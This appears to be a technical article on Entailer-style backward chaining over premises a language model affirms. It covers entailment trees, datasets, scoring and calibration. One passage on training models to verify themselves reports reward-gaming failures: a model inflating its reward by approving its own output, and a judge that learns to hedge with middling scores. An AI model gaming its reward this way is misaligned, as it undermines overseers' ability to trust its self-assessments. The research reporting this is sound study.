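# Answering questions by backward chaining from premises the model itself judges true

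## What the method does and the ideas it rests on

Backward chaining from a model's own premises is a way to get a language model to show which statements support an answer. A program rewrites each candidate answer as a plain statement, asks the model for other statements that would imply it, and keeps only those the same model affirms when asked whether they are true. The program can then look for support for those statements in the same way. It returns the answer with the best surviving chain. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) describes the main example, a system of the same name from the Allen Institute for AI.

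Suppose a question asks which of four objects conducts electricity, and one of the choices is a suit of armor. Entailer turns that choice into the hypothesis "A suit of armor conducts electricity." When the system queries the model directly about whether this is true, the model's answer has low confidence. The system therefore prompts the model for premises, statements that together would support the hypothesis, and the model generates "A suit of armor is made of metal" and "Metals conduct electricity." The system then queries the model about whether each premise is true (self-querying), and the model rates both true with high confidence. If the model also rates the hypothesis as following from the two premises, the system has a chain from the premises to the hypothesis.

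The method tests the other three choices in the same way. For a wooden spoon, the model might propose that wood conducts electricity, but if it then judges this false, the method discards the chain. The method chooses the armor because the model confidently judges two statements true, and these support a statement it was unsure of. Tafjord and colleagues present this as an example of the method at its best.

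The rival procedure is direct answering, in which the model scores each hypothesis from 0 to 1 for truth without building a chain, and the system picks the one with the highest score. Tafjord and colleagues compare direct answering to fast thinking and the chain to slow thinking.

### Why an ordinary explanation is not enough

Language models readily explain their answers when asked, and a user can also prompt them to write out a "chain of thought" before answering. Tafjord and colleagues see two defects in these free-text explanations.

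A model's answer may not follow from its explanation. Macaw, an earlier question-answering model by Tafjord and Clark, chose a penny as something that could conduct electricity and gave one reason, that metal is an electrical conductor. The explanation doesn't mention that a penny is metal. The omission is harmless here because any reader can fill it in, but an explanation with a missing premise can make a wrong answer seem just as well supported.

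The other defect is that the model can write a sentence into an explanation and then answer "no" when asked whether that sentence is true, since nothing in ordinary text generation makes the explanation and the answer agree. Entailer addresses this defect by querying the model about the premises, and it addresses the missing link by querying the model about the step. Tafjord and colleagues call chains that pass "truthful" and "faithful", using both words in narrower senses than the everyday ones.

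### Entailment, and how loose it is

The premises entail the hypothesis, in the sense used in language processing research. NIST's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), the guidelines for a competition in recognizing entailment, gives the standard definition, in which one text entails another if a person reading the first would typically infer that the second is most likely true. The reader may use background knowledge, as long as that knowledge does not establish the conclusion by itself.

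Entailment in this sense, unlike deduction, does not guarantee a true conclusion from true premises. Even the armor step is not a deduction, because it omits the premise that an object made of a conducting material itself conducts, and a suit of lacquered plates on leather straps might not. Tafjord and colleagues call their chains "proofs" but warn that the word is only approximate.

Korman, Mack and colleagues tried several stricter logical notions of entailment in *Defining Textual Entailment* and found counterexamples to all of them. One was strict implication, on which the premises entail a conclusion if it is impossible for them to be true and the conclusion false. A contradiction then entails everything, so "Oswego is and is not the capital of New York" would entail that El Paso is the capital of Texas. Yet "There are Algerians in Paris" would not entail "There are Algerians in France",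 because Paris could come to belong to another country.

Korman and colleagues also amend the standard definition of entailment so that a typical reader need only be justified in drawing the inference. For example, someone who reads that Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath probably won't stop to conclude that he has no morbid fear of bathing, but would be justified in doing so. The amended definition also drops "most likely", because John's entry in a million-ticket raffle makes it most likely that he lost but does not entail that he did.

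Their analysis implies that textual entailment is not transitive, so a chain of acceptable steps does not guarantee that its starting premises entail its conclusion. A mathematician can get from axioms to a theorem by a hundred obvious steps, but no ordinary reader would infer the theorem from the axioms alone, which is a good reason to show the intermediate steps. If each step usually holds but has exceptions, those exceptions can accumulate along the chain. Textual entailment is also non-monotonic, meaning that extra information can cancel an entailment, so a step that looks fine in isolation may fail because of a fact that was left out. For example, "Bill is so responsible" entails that Bill is responsible, unless the sentence before it says that he forgot to set his alarm again and was late for a meeting.

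How much a step may leave unsaid depends on the reader. To a New Zealander, "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" entails that he is from New Zealand, but perhaps not to other readers, so Korman and colleagues define entailment relative to a group of readers. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (2024) shows the same difficulty in a worked example on the armor hypothesis. One pair of premises scores 5 for both factuality and relevance but only 3 for completeness, because it omits that armor is made of metal.

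Inferring a statement is also different from believing it. A person can infer "The moon is made of cheese" from "The moon is made of green cheese" while believing both are false. Entailer relies on this distinction when it scores whether a step is valid independently of whether its premises are true.

### Entailment trees

Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, linked entailment steps into trees. The hypothesis is the root, and the premises that entail it are below it. Each premise may have further premises below it, and a premise with nothing below it is a leaf. If every leaf is true and every step is valid, the tree is a valid chain of reasoning for the hypothesis.

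The armor tree has a single step, but some of Entailer's trees are deeper. One concludes that a magnet will stick to a belt buckle because magnets stick to magnetic metals and a belt buckle is sometimes magnetic. The second premise rests on two others, that buckles are made of metal and that metal is sometimes magnetic. Most readers would accept this argument, but it isn't a valid deduction, because the premises establish only that buckles are sometimes magnetic, and this one might be brass.

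Dalvi and colleagues wanted each step to make one small inference and the whole tree to include, informally, everything a young child would need to know. About a third of the 100 steps they sampled applied a rule given in one of the premises, such as that species with similar characteristics may share an ancestor. Other steps replaced a general term with a specific one ("reflective object" with "mirror") or merged two facts into one sentence.

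### Backward chaining, and where the facts come from

A program can build a tree from either end. Forward chaining starts with known facts and derives whatever follows until it reaches the hypothesis. From "Metals conduct electricity" it might reach conclusions about spoons, coins and wires before it got to armor. Backward chaining starts with the hypothesis and looks for premises that would show it, then for premises that would show those, so the search stays relevant to the question.

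Backward chaining is much older than language models. The programming language Prolog uses it, as do many expert systems, which are programs that reason over rules written by specialists. *NELLIE* (Weir, Clark and Van Durme, 2022) gives an example. To prove that flu is contagious, a program finds the rule that a disease is contagious if it is another name for a contagious disease. It then looks up two stored facts, that flu is another name for influenza and that influenza is contagious. The search ends there because stored facts need no proof.

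Hand-written knowledge bases are expensive and brittle. *Braid* (Kalyanpur, Breloff and Ferrucci, 2020) relaxed the requirement that every rule be stored in advance. It worked backwards through questions about children's stories, such as why a girl named Zoey puts her plant near a sunny window. The story supplied the facts, and a neural model generated missing rules as needed, such as that contact with light makes a plant healthy. A matching function allowed "put" in the story to count as "place" in the question. Other systems used only the material they were given. *METGEN* (2022) discarded sentences that looked irrelevant from a supplied list and assembled trees from the rest. *LAMBADA* (2022) used language models to chain backwards over a supplied theory, a set of facts and rules in plain English.

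Entailer does not need stored facts, although it can accept outside sentences. The model generates the premises and relies on its own judgment that they are true. The search stops at statements the model affirms so strongly that further support would not help.

NELLIE, from the same year, instead required every leaf to match a text in a trusted collection, which makes the search far harder. According to Weir and colleagues, Entailer considers at most a couple of dozen ways of breaking a hypothesis down, while NELLIE has to consider hundreds or thousands to find one whose leaves all match recorded facts. The extra work gives each leaf a source outside the model. Entailer's leaves are supported only by the model's own judgment, so it matters a great deal what it means for the model to affirm a statement.

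### What "belief" means here

Tafjord and colleagues deliberately use a minimal definition of belief. A model believes X if it answers "yes" to "Is X true?", which in practice means a score above 0.5. They write "belief" rather than "knowledge" because the model's opinions may be wrong. A model that affirms "Copper is magnetic" believes it in this sense, and can build a coherent chain of reasoning from it even though it is false.

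Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) use a richer definition of belief in *BeliefBank*. They say that a system appears to believe a statement if its answers are consistent with that statement and with its other beliefs. A system that believes eagles are birds should say so however the question is worded, and should also get the implications right, such as that eagles have feathers. Language models often fail to do this. In one of their examples, a model answered that a swallow has gills, then answered correctly after the system reminded it of its earlier statement that a swallow is not a fish. To reduce such inconsistencies, they stored the model's yes-or-no answers in a memory and used a constraint solver to flip the ones that clashed most with the rest.

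On the richer definition, a model that believed that armor is metal and that metals conduct ought to believe that armor conducts, but this one is unsure. The method depends on that gap, because chaining would add little to direct answering if a model had already drawn every consequence of what it affirms. But a model that hasn't drawn those consequences can also affirm two statements that contradict each other, and then it is unclear what it believes. Tafjord and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but Entailer does nothing about it.

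### The datasets

Four collections of school-level science material recur in work on Entailer, and they are more closely related than their names suggest.

*WorldTree V2* (Xie, Thiem and colleagues, 2020) pairs 5,114 science exam questions with explanations that average six facts each, drawn from a hand-written store of 9,216 facts. Dalvi and colleagues' EntailmentBank contains 1,840 entailment trees with 5,881 steps in all, and its annotators took most of the leaves from WorldTree. Entailer's training data includes EntailmentBank.

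The armor example comes from OpenBookQA (OBQA). In *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018) collected 5,957 four-way multiple-choice questions based on an "open book" of 1,326 elementary science facts. Each crowdworker saw one fact from the book, thought of a second, everyday fact to combine with it, and turned the result into a question. In the armor example, the book fact is that metals conduct electricity, and the everyday fact is that armor is metal. Many of the questions were therefore written from a two-premise step, which suits a system like Entailer well, but in a sample of 100, 21 did not necessarily need the book fact.

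*QuaRTz* (Tafjord, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) contains 3,864 two-choice questions about how one quantity affects another, such as what happens to a city's air quality when it starts producing more pollutants. It also provides 400 background sentences stating the general relationships. Half the questions are reversed versions of the other half, so a system cannot succeed by matching "more" with "more". *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) includes both question sets in its benchmark.

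The book of facts behind OBQA, one of Entailer's two test sets, is a selection from WorldTree. The leaves of the trees used to train Entailer also come largely from WorldTree, so some of the premises it draws "from the model" may be facts from that training data.

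## Preparing a model to propose premises and to judge them

### From a question to hypotheses

In Entailer, a separate model turns the answer options into hypotheses. Tafjord and colleagues trained a copy of T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter language model, on QA2D, a dataset of question-answer pairs rewritten as declarative sentences. Given the question "Is the sky (A) blue (B) yellow", this model outputs "The sky is blue" and "The sky is yellow". A four-way question yields four hypotheses and a true/false question yields two.

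An open question has no answer options to convert, so Entailer samples several candidate answers from Macaw, the earlier question-answering model, and converts each one. If the right answer is not among Macaw's samples, Entailer cannot build a chain to it.

The conversion can also go wrong. For the training data, Tafjord and colleagues took hypotheses from two versions of the converter, a rule-based program, and the hand-written set that came with EntailmentBank. If a source gave the same hypothesis for two options, they discarded its output for that question. Such a hypothesis has lost whatever distinguished the two options, and later scoring cannot restore it.

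### One model, three tasks

A second T5-11B, called Entailer, does everything else. It performs three tasks, and a letter at the end of the input specifies which one to do.

| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Propose premises | "A paperclip is made of metal." | "A paperclip is made of steel." "Steel is a metal." |
| Score a statement (s_d) | "A paperclip is made of steel." | 0.995 |
| Score a step (s_e) | "A paperclip is made of metal", with the two premises above | 0.998 |

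In both scoring tasks the model outputs "true" or "false", and the program computes the score from the probability the model gives to that word. The same task scores hypotheses and premises, so the program can compare the model's confidence in a conclusion with its confidence in the premises supporting it.

If the model proposes "A paperclip is made of lead" and "Lead is a metal", the step should still score high, and only the first premise should score low. The program can have the model propose premises many times to get a range of candidate steps.

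### Why the model needed bad examples

Tafjord and colleagues started from the 1,313 questions in EntailmentBank's training portion and split the questions' entailment trees into 4,175 single steps, which contain about 9,000 premises. The steps are all valid and the premises all true, because annotators wrote the trees to explain correct answers. A model can learn to propose premises from such data, but it can't learn to judge them, because a scorer that gave 1 to every step and premise would fit the data perfectly.

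The bad examples came from an early version of Entailer, trained only on the good examples, which was made to "prove" the three wrong options of each question. With no checking, it always produced some premises. For the hypothesis that a rabbit has six legs, it generated "A rabbit is an animal" and "Animals have six legs".

In the rabbit proof, the first premise is true and the step is valid, since a rabbit would have six legs if all animals did. Only the second premise is false. A single label of "bad" would not have identified that fault, so crowdworkers labelled each premise and each step separately. They first decided whether each premise was generally true, in a commonsense way, and could look it up online. Then they imagined that someone had convinced them of both premises, and decided whether they would believe the conclusion. The instructions included a similar example, in which dogs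 are animals, animals can fly, and so dogs can fly.

The 1,313 questions gave 3,939 of these proofs. Tafjord and colleagues dropped the few with more than two premises and sent the remaining 3,673 to crowdworkers. Three workers judged each proof, and three more were added if the first three reached no majority. After removing the items that still had no majority, the researchers had 7,013 labelled premises and 3,391 labelled steps.

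The labels may have been skewed because workers read in the instructions that all the conclusions were meant to be false. A worker who accepted both premises therefore had a reason to look for a fault in the step. But workers could also report that the facts were generally correct but did not hold in this situation, or that the system had missed a relevant fact.

### Optional inputs, and a frozen model

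Entailer can also take the original question and answer option as input, along with a context of relevant sentences. To train it for this, Tafjord and colleagues duplicated examples with the extra fields filled in. They deliberately varied the quality of the contexts, taking some sentences from the correct explanation, some from related facts that weren't in the explanation, and the weakest from a keyword search over a science-filtered Wikipedia.

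The model was trained for 20,000 steps and then frozen. It answered the OBQA and QuaRTz questions with an empty context and no training on either dataset.

TeachMe, the system in *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022), stores facts that users supply when they correct it and adds up to five of them to the context of a new question. In one exchange, a user told it that a penny is made of copper and that a magnet cannot attract copper. TeachMe could then answer correctly that a magnet won't attract a copper pan. In a test with a simulated user who supplied the key fact for every training question the system got wrong, its accuracy on unseen OBQA questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0%.

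The context can also cause errors. One question asked what uses gills to breathe water, and the system had correctly chosen salmon. It then retrieved a user's irrelevant fact about animals navigating by magnetic patterns, which shifted the scores enough for a bad proof about penguins to win. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues also found that many of the errors TeachMe made before any teaching came from the two scoring tasks, especially the step score, which sometimes rated a bad step as valid.

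### Prompting a general model instead

Someone building such a system today would probably prompt a large general model instead of training a T5. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that this approach could handle all three tasks. They prompted GPT-3 to explain the statement "Plants require CO2 to make their own food" in a two-step chain. It answered that plants use photosynthesis to produce their food, and that photosynthesis requires CO2.

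No preprint from 2024 to November 2026 seems to rebuild the whole Entailer procedure on a current model, but the parts exist separately, and recent work gives some idea of how well each would perform.

Proposing premises looks like the easiest part. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) describes prompting DeepSeek v3.2 for the unstated premises between a given premise and a claim, in one, two or three steps. On request, the same method produced unhelpful premises, which contradict the claim or leave it unsupported. A builder could use these to test whether a judge rejects them.

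Getting output in a usable format is no longer much of an obstacle either. In *Prove What You Can* (2026), a model had to write a proof tree as a structured object in which each claim lists its supports. A program checked that every support existed and that no claim supported itself in a circle, then gave the model one chance to repair a faulty tree. After that, only 2 of 4,085 runs were still invalid. But the premises were given in the problem, so this figure is evidence that a model can follow the format, not that it can propose true premises.

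The closest substitute for Entailer's direct score is P(True), a method that *Not One Belief* (2026) traces to Kadavath and colleagues. The program asks the model whether a proposed answer is true and uses the probability of the word "True" as the score. Entailer does nearly the same thing, but with a specially trained model. The program can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or to pick a phrase such as "somewhat high".

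Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared these three methods on six open-weight models with exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. They asked about all four options in turn, wrong ones included, much as Entailer scores all its hypotheses. To measure how well the scores matched reality they used expected calibration error, which sorts N scored answers into ten bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

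$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If a bin holds answers that a model scores around 0.9, but only 70% of them are right, the bin has a gap of 0.2. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, the calibration error was 0.11 with P(True), 0.41 with percentages and 0.45 with phrases. P(True) did better than percentages on all six chat models.

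P(True) still doesn't guarantee a good score. Its error was 0.02 with the base version of Gemma 3 4B and 0.65 with the instruction-tuned chat version. People use the tuned models, so a builder can't assume that a prompted score of 0.9 means roughly a 90% chance of being true.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models score an answer higher when it appears as their own earlier reply than when it appears in the user's message. The difference averaged 16 percentage points with P(True) and 27 with phrases. This matters a good deal when a model judges premises it has just written. A simple remedy is to put each premise in a fresh prompt, as text from the user. Entailer's format already does something similar, since the scoring input doesn't show who wrote the statement.

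Stated confidence has another weakness. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that models repeat a few high values, and that for instruction-tuned models these don't track accuracy at all. Reasoning models did slightly better. Entailer multiplies the scores within a step, so if every premise and every step got 0.95, every two-premise step would have a combined score of 0.95³, or about 0.86, and the program would have no basis for choosing between them.

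A model's internal activations may contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence lacks. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a direction in these activations that tracks accuracy well, and finds it almost unrelated to the direction for stated confidence. Training can help align stated confidence with accuracy. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training that cut overconfident errors without hurting reasoning. Such training is an option between plain prompting and a purpose-built scorer.

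*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons that token probabilities won and others that they lost, and shows that the winner can change with how the comparison is measured, even for the same answers.

**Scoring a step.** *Memory-QA* (2025) gives a simple recipe. The prompt contains the premise and asks whether it implies the hypothesis, yes or no. The program takes the model's raw scores for the two words, ℓ(Yes) and ℓ(No), and converts them to a probability:

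$$P_{\text{entail}} = \frac{e^{\ell(\text{Yes})}}{e^{\ell(\text{Yes})} + e^{\ell(\text{No})}}$$

The wording of the question needs more thought than the formula. A prompt in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) tells the model to use only the supplied text and to answer yes only if the text logically entails the hypothesis. Banning outside knowledge makes sense because a model that already affirms that paperclips are metal might approve any premises offered for that conclusion. But a model that followed the prompt literally would also reject the armor step, which is not a strict deduction. Crowdworkers' judgments determined how much a step could leave out for Entailer, but a prompt has to be worded to specify this.

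Prompting avoids the labelling and the training, and it allows the use of models with far more scientific knowledge than T5-11B. But it gives up a scorer trained on thousands of labelled premises and steps of the same kind it will judge. A builder who prompts would still be wise to collect some labelled examples, if only to find out what the scores mean.

### VeriCoT: a solver for the steps, a model for the premises

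*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a logic solver, Z3, to check the steps of a chain of thought that a model has already written. A model translates each sentence into formal logic, and Z3 checks whether it follows from what came before. If it doesn't, the model supplies unstated premises from the source document or from common sense, and the solver checks again. A model can then judge whether the premises are acceptable.

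In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, the chain says that a boy, Charlie, was born in 2005, and then that he is at most 18 in 2023. The second statement doesn't follow until the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. They write that the same premise would contradict a mistaken "at most 15". Strictly, it would only fail to support it, since an age of 14 satisfies both limits, but VeriCoT should reject the sentence either way.

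They ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax law (SARA).

| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains that passed, no premises supplied | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Chains that passed, premises supplied | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Correct answers among chains that passed | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Correct answers overall | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |

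Almost no chain passed until the model filled in the premises it had left unstated, so here too success depends mostly on the ability to propose premises. On the puzzles, a pass was a good sign that the answer was correct, but on the biomedical questions it raised the share of correct answers by only three points. Most chains never passed. One tax-law chain failed because it included the statement "there might be jurisdictional implications", and the solver's language cannot express possibility.

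The solver's strictness is still useful because it exposes missing premises. In one chain from Entailer, a magnet sticks to a belt buckle because buckles are sometimes magnetic. Z3 would not accept that step until the model added a premise such as "This buckle is magnetic", which a reader could then question.

Premises remain the weak point. A model acting as judge rated 84% to 93% of the commonsense premises acceptable, depending on the dataset, but this is again a model judging statements that a model wrote. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that although VeriCoT can prove that the formal version of a chain follows from its premises, it cannot guarantee that the premises are right or that the translation matches the original.

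### Training a model to verify its own output

Since Entailer, most work on training models to check themselves has moved to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training strengthens those that earn a reward. *FABSVer* (2026) describes the usual arrangement in mathematics. The model writes a solution, then judges it, and a program rewards the judgment if it agrees with the known answer. Some developers ask for the judgment in a separate prompt, and others ask for it in a follow-up turn of the same conversation. The separate prompt looks safer, given what Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found about models' own replies.

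Practice at solving problems doesn't reliably make a model a better judge. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three small Qwen2.5 models either to solve mathematics problems or only to judge their own solutions. The models then judged solutions by a different model. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, was right 45.6% of the time before training, 46.0% after training to solve and 62.3% after training to judge. For the 3-billion model, training to solve made judging worse. The 7-billion model was an exception, judging almost as well after training to solve (68.8%) as after training to judge (69.5%).

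The reverse transfer, from judging to solving, worked better. Models trained only to judge solutions could solve problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and they used fewer words. Like Tafjord and colleagues, Chen and colleagues took care over bad examples, and they put equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions in each training batch.

This may not carry over to premises. A program can check a mathematical answer against a reference, but no comparable check exists for the premise "Animals can catch prey by cracking open a shell". If a builder uses the model's own verdicts as the reward instead, the model can increase its reward either by writing better output or by approving more of it. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports that when the same weights wrote and judged the output with no safeguard, the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell by about 19 points over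 400 training steps.

A judge can also become useless by hedging. *$V_1$* (2026) describes a model that compared pairs of its own solutions and, without a safeguard called the sparsity threshold, learned to give every solution a middling score such as 0.5. In a separate failure, the model's solutions got worse in ways that made them easier to judge. The remedy was to train the judge only on pairs with at least one correct solution. Entailer was not at risk of any of these failures, because its scorer learned from human labels on a fixed set of examples.

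### One model or two

Another way to stop a judge from drifting is to train it separately from the generator. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes training the judge first, freezing it, and then training only the generator to use its feedback. The generator is rewarded for a correct final answer. Its first attempts also improved, even with no judge present.

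The case for a second model is strongest if the aim is accuracy. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models of up to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. The models judged their own solutions, those of other models in the same family and those of unrelated models. The study measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers its judge accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

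Models gained least from judging their own solutions and most from judging those of models from other families. The better a model was at solving problems, the more often it accepted wrong solutions from itself or from models in its family. Lu and colleagues suggest that a judge favors solutions that resemble its own reasoning. They also note that some recent models already check their work as they go. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their outputs, which leaves little for a second check to add.

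Lu and colleagues tested whole solutions, but the same weakness should affect premises. A model that wrongly judges copper to be magnetic is likely to propose this as a premise and then approve it.

Entailer's chains are also meant to show what the model itself judges true, so a user can find and correct false beliefs in them. If an outside judge deletes the premise about copper, the answer may improve, but the chain no longer shows what the first model would have relied on.

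Only the judging has to stay with one model, so the two aims conflict less than they seem to. The chain shows the beliefs of whichever model scores the hypotheses, premises and steps. The premises can come from anywhere, just as the candidate answers to open questions come from Macaw. A builder could therefore have a model from another family propose the premises and leave all the scoring to the model under study. Evidence from Lu and colleagues suggests that the judge would then also accept fewer mistakes of the kind it would have made itself.

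## Setting the confidence threshold

Once a model has scored a candidate step and its premises, the program has to decide whether to keep it. In Entailer, the program samples k candidate steps for a hypothesis. It discards a step if any premise's direct score, or the entailment score, is below 0.5. From the steps that are left, it picks the one with the highest proof score, which for two premises is

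$$s_r = s_d(p_1) \times s_d(p_2) \times s_e$$

Suppose the model gives the two armor premises 0.98 and 0.99 and the step 0.95. All three pass, and the proof score is 0.92.

The score is the probability of the word "true", so if "false" is the only other word the model might produce, its answer changes from yes to no at 0.5. Tafjord and colleagues report no comparison with other values. They also don't say what the program does if all k candidates fail, although it is supposed to build at least one step for every hypothesis.

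A prompted general model can give some of the probability to words other than "True" and "False". If it gives 0.4 to "True" and 0.1 to "False", the raw score is below 0.5, even though "True" is four times as likely as "False". The threshold should therefore apply to the score normalised over the two words, which is 0.8 here.

### When the filter changes anything

The filter matters only for hypotheses that the model can support weakly at best. No score is above 1, so a step with any item below 0.5 also has a product below 0.5. A discarded step could therefore have won only if every surviving step also had a product below 0.5.

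In those cases, the filter can reverse the choice. For example, if one step has scores of 0.45, 1 and 1, and another has 0.7 for all three items, their products are 0.45 and 0.343. The program would choose the first step without the filter and the second with it. If the scores were accurate probabilities and the errors were independent, the first step would be more likely to be entirely correct. The filter still excludes it because Entailer's chains count as "truthful" only if they contain no premise the model judges false. Whether a "yes" from the model amounts to a belief is a separate question.

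Weir and colleagues score a NELLIE proof by its weakest step instead of by a product. Under this rule, discarding candidate proofs that score below 0.5 would never change which one ranks first, unless it discarded them all, because every remaining proof would score higher than every discarded one. NELLIE also runs several entailment models in a row and rejects a candidate if any of them rejects it. If two models each accepted 20% of bad steps and rejected 10% of good ones, and their errors were independent, together they would accept 4% of bad steps and 81% of good ones.

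The filter can do more harm in a deeper tree than in a single step, because it runs before the program looks for support for the premises. If the armor sentence had been a premise for another hypothesis and scored 0.45, the program would have discarded it without finding the two strong premises that support it.

### How little a threshold on each item guarantees

If two premises and a step each just reach the 0.5 threshold, the product of their scores is 0.125. Three equal scores would each have to be about 0.794 for their product to reach 0.5.

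Deeper trees are much more demanding. A full tree of depth 3 with two premises per step has seven steps and eight leaves, so 15 scores enter the product. (The premises in between get their scores from the steps below them.)

| Score of every item | Product of 3 items | Product of 15 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.00003 |
| 0.8 | 0.512 | 0.035 |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.206 |
| 0.966 | 0.901 | 0.595 |
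| 0.993 | 0.979 | 0.900 |

If errors are independent and a builder wants 90% of chains to be correct in every part, each item in a three-item chain must be right about 96.6% of the time, since 0.966³ is about 0.9. In a 15-item chain, each item must be right about 99.3% of the time.

Errors are probably not independent. A model that is wrong about copper may get two premises wrong in the same chain, and errors that cluster this way spoil fewer chains overall. In the worst case, no two errors fall in the same chain, so a chain's error rate is the sum of its items' error rates. To keep that sum within 10%, the items' error rates can average at most 3.3% with three items and 0.67% with 15. The required reliability is then 96.7% or 99.3%, almost the same as in the independent case. A builder who meets these figures keeps the chain's error rate within 10% however the errors are related.

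They are averages over the accepted items, though, while the threshold is only the minimum score for acceptance. Premises accepted at a threshold of 0.5 could be right 97% of the time if most of them score far above it and the high scores are reliable.

### Scores near 0 and 1

Entailer's scores tend to be far from 0.5. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) reuses Entailer's trained model in a system called REFLEX. REFLEX collects the statements and steps for all of a question's answer options in one graph and, like BeliefBank, uses a constraint solver to flip verdicts that clash. The solver looks for the lowest total penalty, where each flipped verdict and each overridden step adds a penalty. The penalty for a flip is larger the more confident the model was in the original verdict.

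The raw scores were so skewed towards 0 and 1 that Kassner and colleagues rescaled every confidence c before using it as a penalty:

$$c' = e^{k(c-1)}$$

Tuning k on the development portion of EntailmentBank gave a value of 9 for statements. For steps, k was set to 36 and the result was multiplied by 1.02.

| Raw confidence | Rescaled, statement | Rescaled, step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
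| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | about 0 |

A raw score of 0.9 easily passes Entailer's filter, but on this scale it becomes less than 0.5 for a statement and close to 0 for a reasoning step.

Rescaling preserves the order of the scores, so it does not affect a filter on single items if the threshold is rescaled too. It matters when the program combines scores. In REFLEX, flipping two statements with a raw confidence of 0.9 carries a total penalty of 0.81, and flipping one with 0.99 carries a penalty of 0.91, so the solver would flip the two weaker statements. With raw scores, the penalties would be 1.8 and 0.99, and it would flip the stronger one. The rescaled scores are weights for this kind of trade-off, not probabilities, so a score of 0.41 does not mean that the statement has a 41% chance of being true.

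The skew may also explain why an untested threshold of 0.5 caused no obvious problems. If few scores lie between 0.3 and 0.7, moving the threshold within that range changes little. Most of the useful thresholds are probably above 0.9.

### How well calibrated current models are

Calibration, the match between scores and actual accuracy, matters here, and so does discrimination, the extent to which true statements score higher than false ones, whatever the numbers are. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement outscores a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. A threshold fixed in advance at 0.5 relies on calibration, and so does the product of scores. With labelled data, a builder can measure how often statements with a given score are true, and discrimination then matters more than calibration.

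In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) measured discrimination and calibration on short true and false statements similar to Entailer's premises, using Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For English statements, the probability of "True", normalised against "False", had an AUROC of 0.744 but an expected calibration error of about 0.236. Without the normalisation, both figures were worse (0.618 and 0.349).

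The models' normalised scores ranked statements fairly well but were poorly calibrated as probabilities. In English, their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the score and the truth (1 or 0), was 0.266. Lower is better, so this is slightly worse than giving every statement 0.5, which would have produced 0.25 without using any information about the statements.

Srey and colleagues got better results by turning the question around. They compared how likely the model was to write the statement y after a prompt describing a factual statement, $q_1(y)$, and after one describing a non-factual statement, $q_0(y)$. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the score is

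$$\hat{\eta}(y) = \sigma\bigl(\log q_1(y) - \log q_0(y)\bigr)$$

where σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. Anything that makes a sentence likely or unlikely in both cases, such as a rare word, tends to cancel out. In English, the calibration error fell to 0.158 and AUROC rose to 0.778.

The formula can be poorly calibrated when the mix of true and false statements changes. When Srey and colleagues varied the share of false statements from 10% to 90%, the calibration error rose from about 0.1 to as much as 0.4. Giving the formula the actual share of false statements reduced the error to as little as 0.04. Backward chaining also changes the mix. The premises for a right answer are likely to be mostly true, while those for the three wrong answers to a four-choice question will more often be false.

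Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested what a threshold can achieve when a model checks its own work. Five small models answered multiple-choice questions, and each then judged whether its own answer was true or false. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which consists of hard school science questions, and from TruthfulQA, which is about common misconceptions. Phalod then ranked the answers by score and measured how many a system could keep before errors exceeded a limit. The best of the five, Qwen2.5-7B, had these results:

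| | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers before filtering | 60.2% | 52.9% |
| AUROC of the self-check | 0.886 | 0.667 |
| Calibration error | 0.239 | 0.351 |
| Answers kept with at most 20% errors | 66.6% | 0.9% |
| Answers kept with at most 10% errors | 46.3% | 0.3% |

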